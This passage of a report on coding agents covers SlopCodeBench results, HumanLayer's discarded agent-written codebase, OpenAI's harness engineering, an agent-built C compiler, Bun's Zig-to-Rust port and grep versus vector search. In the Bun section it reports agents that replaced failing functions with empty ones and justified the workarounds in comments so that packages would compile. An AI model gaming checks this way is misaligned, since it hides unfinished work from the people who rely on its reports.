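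HumanLayer, which had already abandoned a codebase written by its own agents, reported higher scores in September. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, run once each according to Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026), each solved 10 of the 30 checkpoints in six of the problems under the strict criterion (33.3%). Two runs of the Chinese model Kimi K3 solved eight and seven.

The 33.3% isn't directly comparable with the 14.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 14.3% of the full set with the same version of Codex, so the six problems were probably easier than average. Horthy also warns that the sample was small and the results weren't statistically conclusive. His company sells tools that help people supervise agents, so it benefits from evidence that unsupervised agents do poorly.

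### How far the results apply to a team

SlopCodeBench is designed to work with any programming language, but the published results cover only Python. The main runs used a minimal prompt that asked for a program meeting the specification but didn't ask for maintainable code, and nobody reviewed the code between checkpoints. A team with code review, automatic checks and a good instruction file should do better, though the benchmark can't show by how much.

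The results also describe programs that agents wrote from scratch. Chapados and colleagues separately tested agents on updating established projects to their next release. Even without complexity reports, average erosion changed by less than 0.001, because most of the code was still the original. A team that adds agents to a mature codebase may therefore see little change in its overall numbers for a long time, even if the new code is poor.

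Hidden tests check only how code behaves, so they miss other problems a reviewer might object to. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks and found that code which worked often wasn't usable as it stood, because of its quality, formatting or lack of tests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026) presents a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source maintainers defined what they would accept into their own repositories. The company reports that even the best models struggled. Another new benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, tests whether other agents can use the code libraries that an agent designs. Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 48.9%.

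Sebastian (2026) writes in *If coding is solved, what now?*, a post from the software company Earendil, that asking a language model to grade the code rarely works because judging sloppiness often requires human intuition and taste. Asking maintainers to grade it instead would cost more.

The most serious doubt is whether erosion and verbosity predict the cost of maintaining a program. In the May version, Orlanski and colleagues compared measures of the code at one checkpoint with the pass rate and cost at the next:

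| Measure of the current code | Correlation with the next pass rate | Correlation with the next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | -0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | -0.042 | 0.114 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | -0.117 | 0.356 |
| Total number of lines | -0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion had almost no relation to whether the agent would pass the next tests. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in the agent's bill for the next checkpoint (0.167 squared), while the number of lines accounted for 25%. Changing the cutoff or how the formula counts length made little difference. The number of lines isn't necessarily the cause, because longer programs also tend to come later in a problem, when the requirements may be harder. The agent's bill may also differ a lot from the hours a person would need to understand the code.

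The two measures also miss some kinds of slop. *TRIM* (2026) studies edits that someone could remove from an agent's change without making any test fail. Such an edit may be clean code that the program doesn't need. In *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu*, Dobler (2026) reports on newer benchmarks in which agents write better code, but 73% to 100% of their solutions still rebuild functions that a library already provides. A search for duplicated lines within the program wouldn't find these rebuilt functions.

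Erosion can also conflict with other measures of structure, as it did in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026), which compared agents' changes to two software architectures. If a team wants an early warning, program length and the complexity of the largest function are easier to measure than erosion, and they better predicted the cost of the next change in Orlanski and colleagues' data.

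## Two codebases written by agents: HumanLayer's and OpenAI's

The programs in SlopCodeBench grow over about five checkpoints, and nobody depends on them. In the summer of 2025, two companies began letting agents write products that people used. Horthy's company, HumanLayer, threw its codebase away after a few months. A team at OpenAI reported after five months that its codebase, about thirty times the size of HumanLayer's, was still growing.

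### HumanLayer's four processes

HumanLayer made software for programmers who run several coding agents at once. In *Harness Engineering is not Enough*, Horthy (2026) describes how the team went "full lights off" in July 2025, meaning that agents wrote the code and nobody read it. The phrase comes from factories that need no lighting because only robots work in them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, the team also deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover.

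The agents wrote 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, including a state machine that ran across four processes. A state machine is code that is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as "running" or "waiting for approval", and moves between them in response to events. A process is a running program with its own memory, so the four had to share updates by sending messages, which they did in three different ways.

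Suppose a user approves a command just as the agent's session ends. One process may treat the session as approved while another treats it as finished, depending on which message arrives first. This is a race condition, a bug that depends on the order of events. If each of the four processes has, say, five possible states, the whole system has 5⁴, or 625, combinations, and probably nobody has thought about most of them. An agent that opens one file sees the logic of only one process.

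HumanLayer's code had at least one such bug. In *Coding Agents, Chaos, and the Future of Dev Work with Dexter Horthy*, an episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, Horthy traced it through a desktop app and its front end, a background program written in Go, the Claude Code sessions that program starts, and a small server that passes approval requests all the way back. He knows the cause and keeps the bug as a test for new models.

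Accounts differ on how long the experiment lasted. The Agentic AI Foundation gives three or four months, while Horthy said on the podcast that the team tried not reading the code for about six months. The accounts may differ because the team stopped reading gradually. In *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (Dex, 2025), an August 2025 essay signed with his first name, Horthy wrote that he learned to stop reading every line over about eight weeks, and that the change was uncomfortable. He still read the tests carefully.

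In November or December, the team archived the codebase and started again. Horthy says in Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy* that by then it was easier to rebuild the program than to repair everything wrong with it. But on Screaming in the Cloud he said the team could have fixed the code, and wanted to rethink other parts of the architecture anyway. Agents had also made rewriting less work. The decision therefore shows that rebuilding had become more attractive than repair, but not that the code was impossible to fix.

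### The failure that Opus 4.1 could not trace

A production failure at HumanLayer has become a standard warning. Claude Opus 4.1 could not find the cause. According to Scott's retelling in *Your Team Is Building With AI. Nobody Wrote Down How*, people took days to trace it to a wrongly routed primary key (the value that identifies a row in a database table), and then three weeks to relearn the code.

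The failure probably belongs to the same experiment. In his keynote, Horthy says that the team tried lights-off coding in July 2025, and that anyone who does this seriously will hit a problem the agent can't solve. He describes a site that is down while someone digs through code they stopped reading three months earlier. He doesn't mention the primary key or Opus 4.1 there. Those details come from a July 2026 interview with him. YouTube Summaries' *Context Engineering with Dex Horthy* (2026) places the failure in code that the team had stopped reading.

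If the three months are literal, the failure happened in about October, which would explain why Horthy's essay of 29 August doesn't mention it. The essay does say that the whole team lost two weeks to a race condition in August. The failure may not have ended the experiment by itself, since Horthy once thought it acceptable for such episodes to happen occasionally when working fast. He changed his mind because agents now produce so much more code.

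### Research, plan, implement

The August essay also sets out the method for which HumanLayer became known. It divides a task into three steps, with a fresh context for each:

1. Research: an agent, often with subagents, reads the relevant code and writes a short document about which files matter and how information flows between them. A person checks it.
2. Plan: a new session starts from that document and lists the changes, the files and the tests for each phase. A person corrects the list.
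3. Implement: another session works through the plan. On complex jobs, the agent writes its progress back into the plan file after each phase that passes its tests, so that a fresh session can continue from there.

Horthy calls this "frequent intentional compaction". Unlike in automatic compaction, the programmer chooses when to compact, and the result is a file that a person can read and correct. The research step can reduce 100,000 tokens of reading to a 10,000-token document. Programmers give small changes directly to the agent, without these steps.

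Plans are worth reviewing, Horthy argues, because a bad line in a plan can lead to hundreds of bad lines of code, and a mistake in the research can lead to thousands. Reading a plan is also less work. One of the company's most productive programmers was submitting 2,000 lines of Go every few days, and Horthy could manage to read 200 lines of plan instead.

He tested the method on BAML, a programming language with a codebase of 300,000 lines of Rust, though he hardly knew Rust. The first research document wrongly concluded that the bug he had picked didn't exist, so he threw it away and started again with more guidance. He then had agents write one plan with the research and one without. He thought both would have worked, but the plan with research put the fix in a better place. A maintainer approved that version by the next morning without knowing about the experiment.

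A few weeks later, Horthy and BAML's Vaibhav Gupta produced 35,000 lines of code in seven hours for two features that Gupta estimated would take three to five days each. By the time the essay appeared, the maintainers had merged one of the two. Another seven-hour attempt, on the Java version of the Parquet data format, failed because the research hadn't gone far enough into the code's dependencies. Horthy thought such a job probably needs at least one person who knows the codebase well.

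BAML had such people, and they decided which changes to accept. HumanLayer also used specifications, plans and research on its own product, and it archived that codebase. The essay marks the goal "no slop" as met because BAML's maintainers had accepted the fix. One accepted fix is weak evidence of what a codebase will be like after months of changes that nobody reads.

Horthy has since revised the method. He told Heavybit that he used to advise people to read the plans instead of the code, but now doubts that models can write good code unattended. The early plans also saved less time than he had hoped. They spelled out nearly every changed line, so a reviewer spent 20 minutes on the plan and another 20 on the code. Models also tended to plan layer by layer, with the whole database first and the user interface last, so nobody could try anything until about 2,000 lines existed.

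The newer version starts with the product's behaviour and the architecture. People and the agent then agree on the types, the function signatures and which functions call which, a step Horthy thinks most people skip. The agent builds thin slices that work end to end, and people review the code again.

### The 40% rule of thumb

Horthy's essay recommends keeping the context window between 40% and 60% full, depending on how complex the problem is. Programmers often shorten this to a warning not to fill more than about 40%, after which the agent enters what Horthy calls the "dumb zone".

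This is a rule of thumb. Horthy gives no measurements for it, and his own figures have moved:

| Advice | Tokens | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, with about 170,000 usable tokens | 68,000 to 102,000 | 40–60% |
| 2026, where good results end, in a 1-million-token window | 100,000, or up to 200,000 for strong models | 10–20% |
| 2026, where he stops, in the same window | 300,000 to 400,000 | 30–40% |

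The 2025 advice and the first 2026 figure roughly match in tokens but not in percentage. That would make sense if the damage depends on how much the model has to read rather than how much room is left. The long-input tests give no reason to expect a common limit in either tokens or percentage, because models and tasks differed so much. A team can still use the rule as a reminder to write the handover file early, while the programmer can choose what goes into it.

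### OpenAI's million lines

OpenAI's team made its first commit to an empty repository in late August 2025. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that Codex, starting with GPT-5, wrote everything from then on, including all the code, the tests, the documentation and the first AGENTS.md, with a few existing templates as a guide. After five months, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged about 1,500 changes. The team began with three engineers and grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, and some outside testers had access.

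Lopopolo puts the output at 3.5 merged changes per engineer per day. A million lines divided by 1,500 changes is about 670 lines each, so reading everything would have meant about 2,300 lines a day for each engineer. Horthy had already found 2,000 lines every few days too much. At OpenAI, people may review a change but don't have to. Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents for reviews and continues until those agents are satisfied.

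The team estimates that the product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the same product by hand, so this is a guess by employees of the company that sells Codex. It is also unclear how much handwritten code a million lines would correspond to, since the count includes documentation and internal tools and, as SlopCodeBench showed, agents tend to write more than people do.

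Progress was slow at first. When an agent failed, the engineers asked which tool or piece of information it lacked and had Codex add it to the repository. One addition let each agent start its own copy of the product, operate it through a browser and search its logs and performance data. An engineer could then ask for a startup time below 800 milliseconds, and the agent could measure whether it had succeeded. Some runs lasted more than six hours.

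In *Harness Engineering*, a response to Lopopolo, Böckeler (2026) objects that the measures he describes all concern the quality of the code's structure, and that none verify that the software does what it should. This is a little harsh, because Lopopolo describes agents reproducing a bug in the running product, recording a video of it and then recording a second one of the fix. But he gives no defect rates, and the agents that write the code also do most of the checking.

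The team's merging policy adds to the doubt. Few checks can block a change, and the team often just reruns a test that fails only some of the time. Lopopolo argues that when agents work this fast, waiting wastes more time than correcting mistakes later. But occasional test failures are also a typical symptom of a race condition, the kind of bug that HumanLayer lost two weeks to.

### A map and a docs directory

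OpenAI's team first put all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md, which Lopopolo says failed for several reasons. The file took up context that the agent needed for the task and the code. With so many rules marked as important, agents couldn't tell which ones mattered and copied whatever was nearby. Rules went out of date and nobody removed them. A single block of text is also hard for a program to check.

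His summary of the lesson is to "give Codex a map, not a 1,000-page instruction manual". At the 400 tokens per page that Anthropic's figures imply, a manual of that length would fill a 200,000-token window twice. The map is an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines, and most of the knowledge is in other files:

| Location | Content |
|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | Pointers to the other documents |
| `ARCHITECTURE.md` | An overview of the product's areas and layers |
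| `docs/design-docs/` | Design decisions, with a note on whether someone has verified them |
| `docs/exec-plans/` | Active plans, completed plans and a list of known shortcomings |
| `docs/product-specs/` | What each feature should do |
| `docs/QUALITY_SCORE.md` | A grade for each area and layer |

An agent working on the design of a login page would start with the map and follow the pointer to the relevant document without opening the others. This extra step can fail, because an agent may not follow a pointer whose importance it doesn't recognise. Lopopolo gives no numbers comparing the two arrangements, though researchers have since run controlled tests of instruction files.

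Small changes get a temporary plan. For complex work, the agent keeps a plan in the repository, with a record of its progress and a log of its decisions. In the web shop, a log entry reading "spread the voucher over all items, no rule found" would have shown the next programmer that €16.67 was the agent's own choice.

Lopopolo keeps all this in the repository because an agent can't use information it can't access. If a team agrees on a design in a chat channel, the agent knows as little about it as someone who joins the company three months later.

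Documents can still become outdated, so the team checks them automatically. Linters, programs that examine files without running them, confirm that documents link to each other and follow the required structure. It is harder to test whether a description still matches the code, so an agent regularly looks for mismatches and proposes corrections.

### How a review comment becomes an automatic check

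According to Lopopolo, documentation wasn't enough to keep the code consistent, so the team also enforces its architecture with programs. Each area of the product has the same layers in the same order: types, config, repo, service, runtime and user interface. Dependencies may run in only one direction. In the web shop, such a rule would let the refund page use the code that calculates refunds, but that code couldn't use the page. Features that every area needs, such as login, come in through a single interface called Providers.

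Custom linters and tests reject any change that breaks these rules. Other linters limit the size of files and check how agents name data types and write log entries. Within these limits, agents have a lot of freedom. For example, they must check the form of any data that enters the system, but the team doesn't prescribe a library for this.

Lopopolo says companies usually postpone an architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers. An agent can easily follow a rule that people would find pedantic, and once the rule exists, it applies to every later change.

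Many rules start as something a person noticed. The team turns review comments and bug reports into documentation, and moves a rule into code when the documentation doesn't work well enough. Lopopolo doesn't follow one rule through these stages, but the web shop's rule about whole cents could go through them like this:

1. An agent writes a refund function that calculates in decimal euros. A programmer comments on the change that all amounts have to be whole cents, and the agent corrects the function. The next session starts without that comment.
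2. Another agent makes the same mistake in the voucher code. The programmer has the agent write the rule into `docs/money.md` and add a pointer to AGENTS.md. Later agents can now find the rule, but they may not open the file.
3. It happens a third time. An agent writes a linter that rejects decimal number types in every folder that handles money.

The linter's error message could be:

```
refunds.py:41: decimal number in money code.
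Store amounts as whole cents. Use Cents from shared/money.py.
Reason and exceptions: docs/money.md
```

Lopopolo's team writes its messages this way so that the instruction for fixing a mistake enters the agent's context together with the error. An agent dozens of files into a job gets the rule right after breaking it. In a session without the mistake, the message uses no tokens.

The linter only recognises the pattern its author thought of. An agent could pass it by storing the price as text.

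### From Friday clean-ups to daily ones

Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. At first, OpenAI's three engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working time, removing what they called "AI slop". The time for cleanup didn't increase as the agents produced more code.

The team therefore wrote a set of "golden principles". One tells agents to use the shared helper functions instead of writing their own. Another forbids guessing at the structure of external data. Agents now regularly search the code for violations, update the quality grades and propose small corrections. A person can review most of these corrections in less than a minute, and they then merge automatically. So short a review is enough for a change that swaps one helper function for another, but hardly for a redesign.

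Daily cleaning matters if bad patterns spread by imitation. If a pattern appeared in 20 places and the number of copies grew by 10% a day, there would be about 39 copies after a week and about 350 after 30 days. Lopopolo compares such shortcomings to a high-interest loan, which is cheaper to repay in small amounts.

Horthy is sceptical of letting agents refactor code (reorganise it without changing what it does) on their own. When he asked Claude Fable to rework 5,000 lines of HumanLayer's worst front-end code, it removed the patterns he had named but introduced others he considered harmful. He says he almost always throws away the result of an open-ended request to improve the code. Lopopolo's experience is compatible with this, because the clean-up agents at OpenAI look for violations of specific written rules.

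HumanLayer later adopted a similar routine on a smaller scale. Every night, an agent runs a linter, fixes one problem and proposes one small change. Scott mentions four such nightly changes, and a person reads each one before it is merged.

### Why one survived

The two cases differ in almost every respect except the one that Horthy emphasises:

| | HumanLayer | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July to about November 2025 | Late August 2025 to the report in February 2026 |
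| Size | 30,000 to 40,000 lines | About 1 million lines |
| Supervision | People read plans and tests but little of the code | People write the prompts, and code review is optional |
| Enforced structure | No comparable rules reported | Fixed layers, custom linters and structural tests |
| Clean-up | Bad code left in place on purpose | Weekly by people, then continuously by agents |
| Models | Claude, including Opus 4.1 | Codex, at first with GPT-5 |
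| Outcome | Archived and rebuilt | In use and growing |

People at both companies read little of the code, so that alone can't explain why HumanLayer's codebase failed. Nor can size, because OpenAI's was larger and survived. Enforced structure and clean-up are the obvious explanations, but OpenAI's engineers also spent most of their effort on the agents' working environment, were building a different kind of product, and may have had better models. Joe Ruscio, who interviewed Horthy for Heavybit, dates a sudden improvement in coding models to November 2025, about when HumanLayer gave up. OpenAI's experiment continued for roughly three months after that. With only two cases and so many differences between them, nobody can tell which factor mattered.

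OpenAI may also have reported too early. Horthy thinks agents begin to struggle with a codebase after three to six months, and Lopopolo wrote after only five months. Lopopolo says nobody yet knows how the architecture of such a system will hold up over years. He also warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment.

Like HumanLayer, OpenAI has a commercial interest in its conclusion. Böckeler points out that the company benefits if people believe that AI can maintain code.

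Horthy (2026) disputes the idea that a better harness is enough. The slides to his keynote, *why software factories fail*, show Lopopolo's article next to slogans such as "code is free". His argument rests on how companies train coding models. The model receives a repository from just before a programmer fixed a bug and attempts the fix many times. Attempts that pass hidden tests earn a reward, so a clumsy fix that passes earns as much as an elegant one. The harm from bad design appears months later, too late to count in training. Adding a second model as a judge is of limited help, he argues, because a model that recognised good code would probably have written it already.

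In June, Horthy conceded that he couldn't prove this without a good benchmark for maintainability. His later runs on SlopCodeBench were too small to settle it.

OpenAI's method partly avoids the problem. A linter doesn't need a model with good taste, because a person has already recognised the fault and described it, but this only works for faults that someone can describe in advance. HumanLayer's state machine might have passed OpenAI's dependency checks, since programs that exchange messages through sockets don't have to import each other's code. A person looking at a diagram of the four processes would probably have objected at once. The disagreement depends on how many of the serious mistakes are ones that a person would notice but nobody could have described in advance, and neither account includes a count.

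### Reports since February 2026

OpenAI's team has gone further. According to Web Directions, it built Symphony, a service that manages many agents at once. If a change isn't good enough to merge, the agents can throw away the whole working copy and start again, which removes the damage to the files as well as to the conversation, as long as nothing has reached the main code. The team also has agents study the logs of earlier sessions and add what they learn to the repository.

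It is less clear what a team with an old codebase can copy. OpenAI started from nothing and could make every file follow the rules. Böckeler compares adding such a harness to an older program with running a code checker on it for the first time and being overwhelmed by warnings. She doubts the effort is always worthwhile. She also points out that OpenAI's team worked on its harness for five months, so other teams shouldn't expect quick results.

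Horthy still thinks engineers have to read code. In August 2026, he doubted that linters and AI reviewers could replace them, according to his speaker page at the AI Engineer conference (*Dex Horthy*, 2026). In November, HumanLayer joined Factory, a company that describes its goal as "autonomous, self-improving software" (Factory, 2026).

HumanLayer's second codebase, which the company built after it had gone back to reading code, would be a closer comparison for its first than OpenAI's is. The first was open source, and the company released the core of its later product on 23 October, so anyone could run SlopCodeBench's quality measures on both.

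## A compiler and a port: long agent runs with a fixed target

HumanLayer and OpenAI were still working out how the products they were building should behave. In three projects from 2026, the agents had a fixed target, either an existing program or a language with established tests. These projects are the best evidence that long agent runs don't have to go wrong.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

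A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini in February 2026, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler without internet access. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

Although the run was long, most of its sessions must have been fairly short, since on average each cost about $10 and left 50 lines of finished code. A script started a new session whenever one ended. The new agent read the project's notes and progress files, picked a task, and claimed it by adding a file such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt` to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. Context rot could therefore build up only within a session, and information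 passed from one session to the next only through files.

The compiler is 100,000 lines of Rust. It can build a working version of Linux for three processor families, as well as the database PostgreSQL, the video program FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

### Test output that an agent can search

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback the agents received. If 2,000 tests each print one line of 15 tokens, a single run adds 30,000 tokens to the context. Seven runs would overflow a 200,000-token window, mostly with reports of passing tests. Under Carlini's rule, the harness should print a few lines at most, with totals already calculated, and write the details to a log file.

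The agent can then search the log with grep. Suppose the log reports a failure like this:

```
ERROR in test_if_17
  expected exit code 0, got 139
```

A search for `ERROR` returns the name of the test but not the reason, which is on the next line. The agent has to run another command for each failure, or guess how many extra lines to print. Carlini therefore wants both on the same line:

```
ERROR test_if_17: expected exit code 0, got 139
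```

Now one search lists every failure with its reason.

The agents also could not keep track of time and would spend hours running tests. Carlini added a `--fast` option that runs a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differs between agents but stays the same for each agent, so an agent can tell when a test that used to pass starts to fail. Sixteen independent samples of 10% would together cover about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

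Carlini didn't compare runs with and without these rules, so they rest on his experience with this project.

### Where the compiler stalled

While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was harder because compiling it is one large task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

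Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If not, the harness moved some of the new compiler's files to GCC and tried again. If one of 64 files is at fault, halving the group six times finds it. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files, although some pairs of files failed only together and needed a further search.

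In Mittal's model of dependent steps, one mistake ruins every step after it. Carlini used GCC to break such a chain into small tasks, each with its own check, so a failed attempt meant running another session, not losing the whole project.

Even with a fixed target, new features frequently broke old ones late in the project. Carlini added stricter automatic checks, but the compiler was close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do, and he couldn't fully fix several remaining faults. For example, Linux on x86 processors starts in an old 16-bit mode and allows 32 kilobytes for that code. The new compiler's output took more than 60, so GCC compiles that part instead. The new compiler also produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all its optimisations switched off, even though Carlini had assigned one agent to improve their efficiency.

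### Eleven days from Zig to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, including Claude Code. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and its founder, Jarred Sumner, now works there. Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. It kept crashing or leaking memory because its code released memory too early, twice or not at all. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes and handles most of the cleanup automatically.

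Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how up to 64 agents at a time, running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, ported 535,496 lines of Zig between 3 and 14 May. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide, `PORTING.md`.
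2. Agents traced how long each piece of stored data had to stay in memory, which Rust code often has to state and Zig code doesn't. They recorded this in `LIFETIMES.tsv`.
3. After a trial with three files, agents translated all 1,448.
4. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A script grouped them by package, and the agents used the result as a to-do list.
5. Agents got simple commands to work, then the full test suite.

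For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate contexts and saw only the change, without the author's reasoning. They were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled but released memory that a library was still using.

Sumner mostly watched the output, and when something went wrong, he had Claude change the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, agents told to make every package compile replaced functions that had errors with empty ones and added long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

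Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port once the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and reports that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

The rewrite was also fast enough that its target didn't change along the way. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that someone then has to port.

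### Nineteen regressions

By July, the Bun team had found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner gives these examples:

| Zig version | Rust version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code inside an assertion (a built-in check) in every build | Left that code out of release builds | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
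| Ignored a stray last byte in certain text | Treated it as a fatal error | Bun crashed |
| Processed colour markers before filling in values | Processed them afterwards | The package name `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` |
| Had room for 8.4 million file names | Had room for 270,272 | Bun crashed in some large projects |

In the last case, the Zig code gave the right size for a block of memory, but the agent wrote 64 as a placeholder, with a comment saying that "Phase B" would supply the real value. The placeholder was still there after the merge. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. No test used enough file names to reveal the problem, but a text search for "Phase B" would have found the comment.

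### GitHub's gradual replacement

GitHub moved the harness behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the port cost around $120,000 in tokens and took roughly three weeks of work by Stephen Toub, the engineer who drove most of it. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

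Sumner had replaced everything at once because he expected an incremental port to require a lot of temporary code. GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way. Downie (2026) notes in *Making the migration affordable* that the existing end-to-end tests ran against the new code throughout. Jovanović (2026) writes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub's colleagues helped with reviews, but no human read all of the Rust code.

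| | C compiler | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Test suites and GCC | Zig program and its tests | TypeScript program and its tests |
| Rust code | 100,000 lines | About 780,000 lines by July | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 2 weeks | 11 days to the merge | 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of model use | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |

### Which decisions the target settles

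According to Engineer's Codex, such projects succeed because the old program acts as a specification. If agents ported the web shop to another language, they wouldn't have to decide how vouchers affect refunds. The new code would have to refund the same amount as the old code, whether or not anyone at the shop ever chose that amount. A port therefore leaves far fewer decisions to make about behaviour than a new product like OpenAI's.

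The old program doesn't determine how to build the new one, though. Bun's Zig code was a single unit, but Sumner wanted about 100 Rust packages so that the program would compile faster. Rust packages can't depend on each other in a circle, as many parts of Bun's code did, so the agents had to decide where each piece belonged. Breaking the circles revealed the 16,000 errors. The Zig code also had no explicit record of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Agents could infer this from the code, but it took a separate round of analysis and review.

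Sumner and the agents wrote down many of these decisions before translating the files. Sumner also removed many design questions by deciding to keep the old architecture and tidy up later. So the port supports the case for written plans as much as for fixed targets.

An old program can also be an incomplete specification. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss its hidden behaviour. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) adds that some constraints on old systems aren't in the repository, such as expectations that other teams depend on. Even Bun's 1.4 million checks missed 19 regressions.

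Comparing the port's output directly with the original's is a stricter check. Willison (2026) quotes a programmer who used agents to port parts of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust and required byte-for-byte identical output. The port came to about 25,000 lines, took two weeks and caused no regressions. But the programmer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, and the ported parts were fairly self-contained, so their output was easier to compare than a web server's.

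*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code plugin that automates some of this checking. The plugin runs the old and new programs on identical inputs. It also inserts defects to see whether the tests catch them. In the web shop, it could break the German checkout. The tests would still pass because they use French orders, and the team would learn about the gap before a customer did.

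The fixed target can't fully explain why these projects succeeded. HumanLayer's failed experiment used Opus 4.1 and earlier models, while these projects used much stronger models and had large budgets and expert supervision. Nobody has run the same agents on comparable projects with and without an existing program to copy. All three accounts also come from companies that sell coding agents.

### How maintainable the results have proved

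The C compiler offers little evidence about maintenance. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) observed in July that nobody had changed the compiler's repository for months. Carlini considers the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework and the Swift language, reviewed it and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

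Bun is a better test because people depend on it. Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old, so anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. The similarity helps only if the old code was good. Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argues that it wasn't, and that code quality was Bun's main problem. Kelley created Zig, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. In July, about 27,000 lines of the port were in `unsafe` blocks, where Rust permits operations that its compiler can't check for safety. Sumner expects that number to fall.

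Getting from the merge to a stable release took much longer than the port itself. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* recounts that Sumner had announced the release for 7 July. It came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. On 27 July, Lockwood found 2,475 open changes proposed by Bun's bot, almost twice as many as on 9 July. He suggested that the total cost might be approaching $800,000, but he was assuming $10,000 a day.

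The port was usable despite the delay. Claude Code had been running on it since 17 June, which Willison (2026) confirmed in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. The August release fixed more than 2,900 issues, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), and an October update fixed another 166. These fixes show that the team could still change the code five months after the merge, within the three to six months in which Horthy expects agents to start struggling. The counts don't show how much work each fix took or how many of the bugs came from the port. The October update also added a type checker that passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. Sumner (2026) describes it in *Bun v1.4.3* as another port.

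## Why Claude Code dropped its vector index for text search

Agents working on a port have a list of files to translate, but in everyday work an agent first has to find the relevant code. Early versions of Claude Code did this with a vector index, which Anthropic soon replaced with grep and similar tools. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with its own agent, kept its index and reports that the index helps.

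### One question, two kinds of search

Suppose a programmer at the web shop asks, "where do we retry failed payments?" With a vector index, most of the work happens before the question arrives:

1. A program splits every file into fragments, such as single functions or blocks of 1,000 characters.
2. An embedding model turns each fragment into a list of numbers, and a database stores the list with the fragment's location.
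3. When the programmer asks the question, the same model turns it into numbers too.
4. The database returns the fragments with the most similar numbers, say the top ten, and the agent reads them.

Text search needs no preparation, but the agent has to guess what to look for:

1. It searches for `retry.*payment` and finds nothing.
2. It searches for `retry` and gets 80 lines, mostly from code that repeats failed network requests.
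3. It limits the search to the `payments` folder and gets three lines. One of them defines a function called `retry_charge`.
4. It reads the function, searches for its name and finds the nightly job that calls it. It can now answer, so it stops.

This works because one result supplies the name for the next search, but it fails if the agent never tries the right word. If the shop's function is called `resubmit_declined` and is in `dunning.py` (dunning means chasing unpaid bills), searches for "retry", "failed" and "payment" may all miss it. A vector index would probably find it. Cursor's documentation has a similar example, in which a question about authentication leads to `middleware/session.ts`, a file that doesn't contain the word "authentication".

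Vector search is weaker on rare, exact names. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, compared it with BM25, a formula that ranks files by the query's words and gives rare words more weight. (Grep doesn't rank its results.) They scored each search from 0 to 1 by how high the right files came in the first ten results. If there is one right file and it comes in position *r*, the score is

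$$\frac{1}{\log_2(1 + r)}$$

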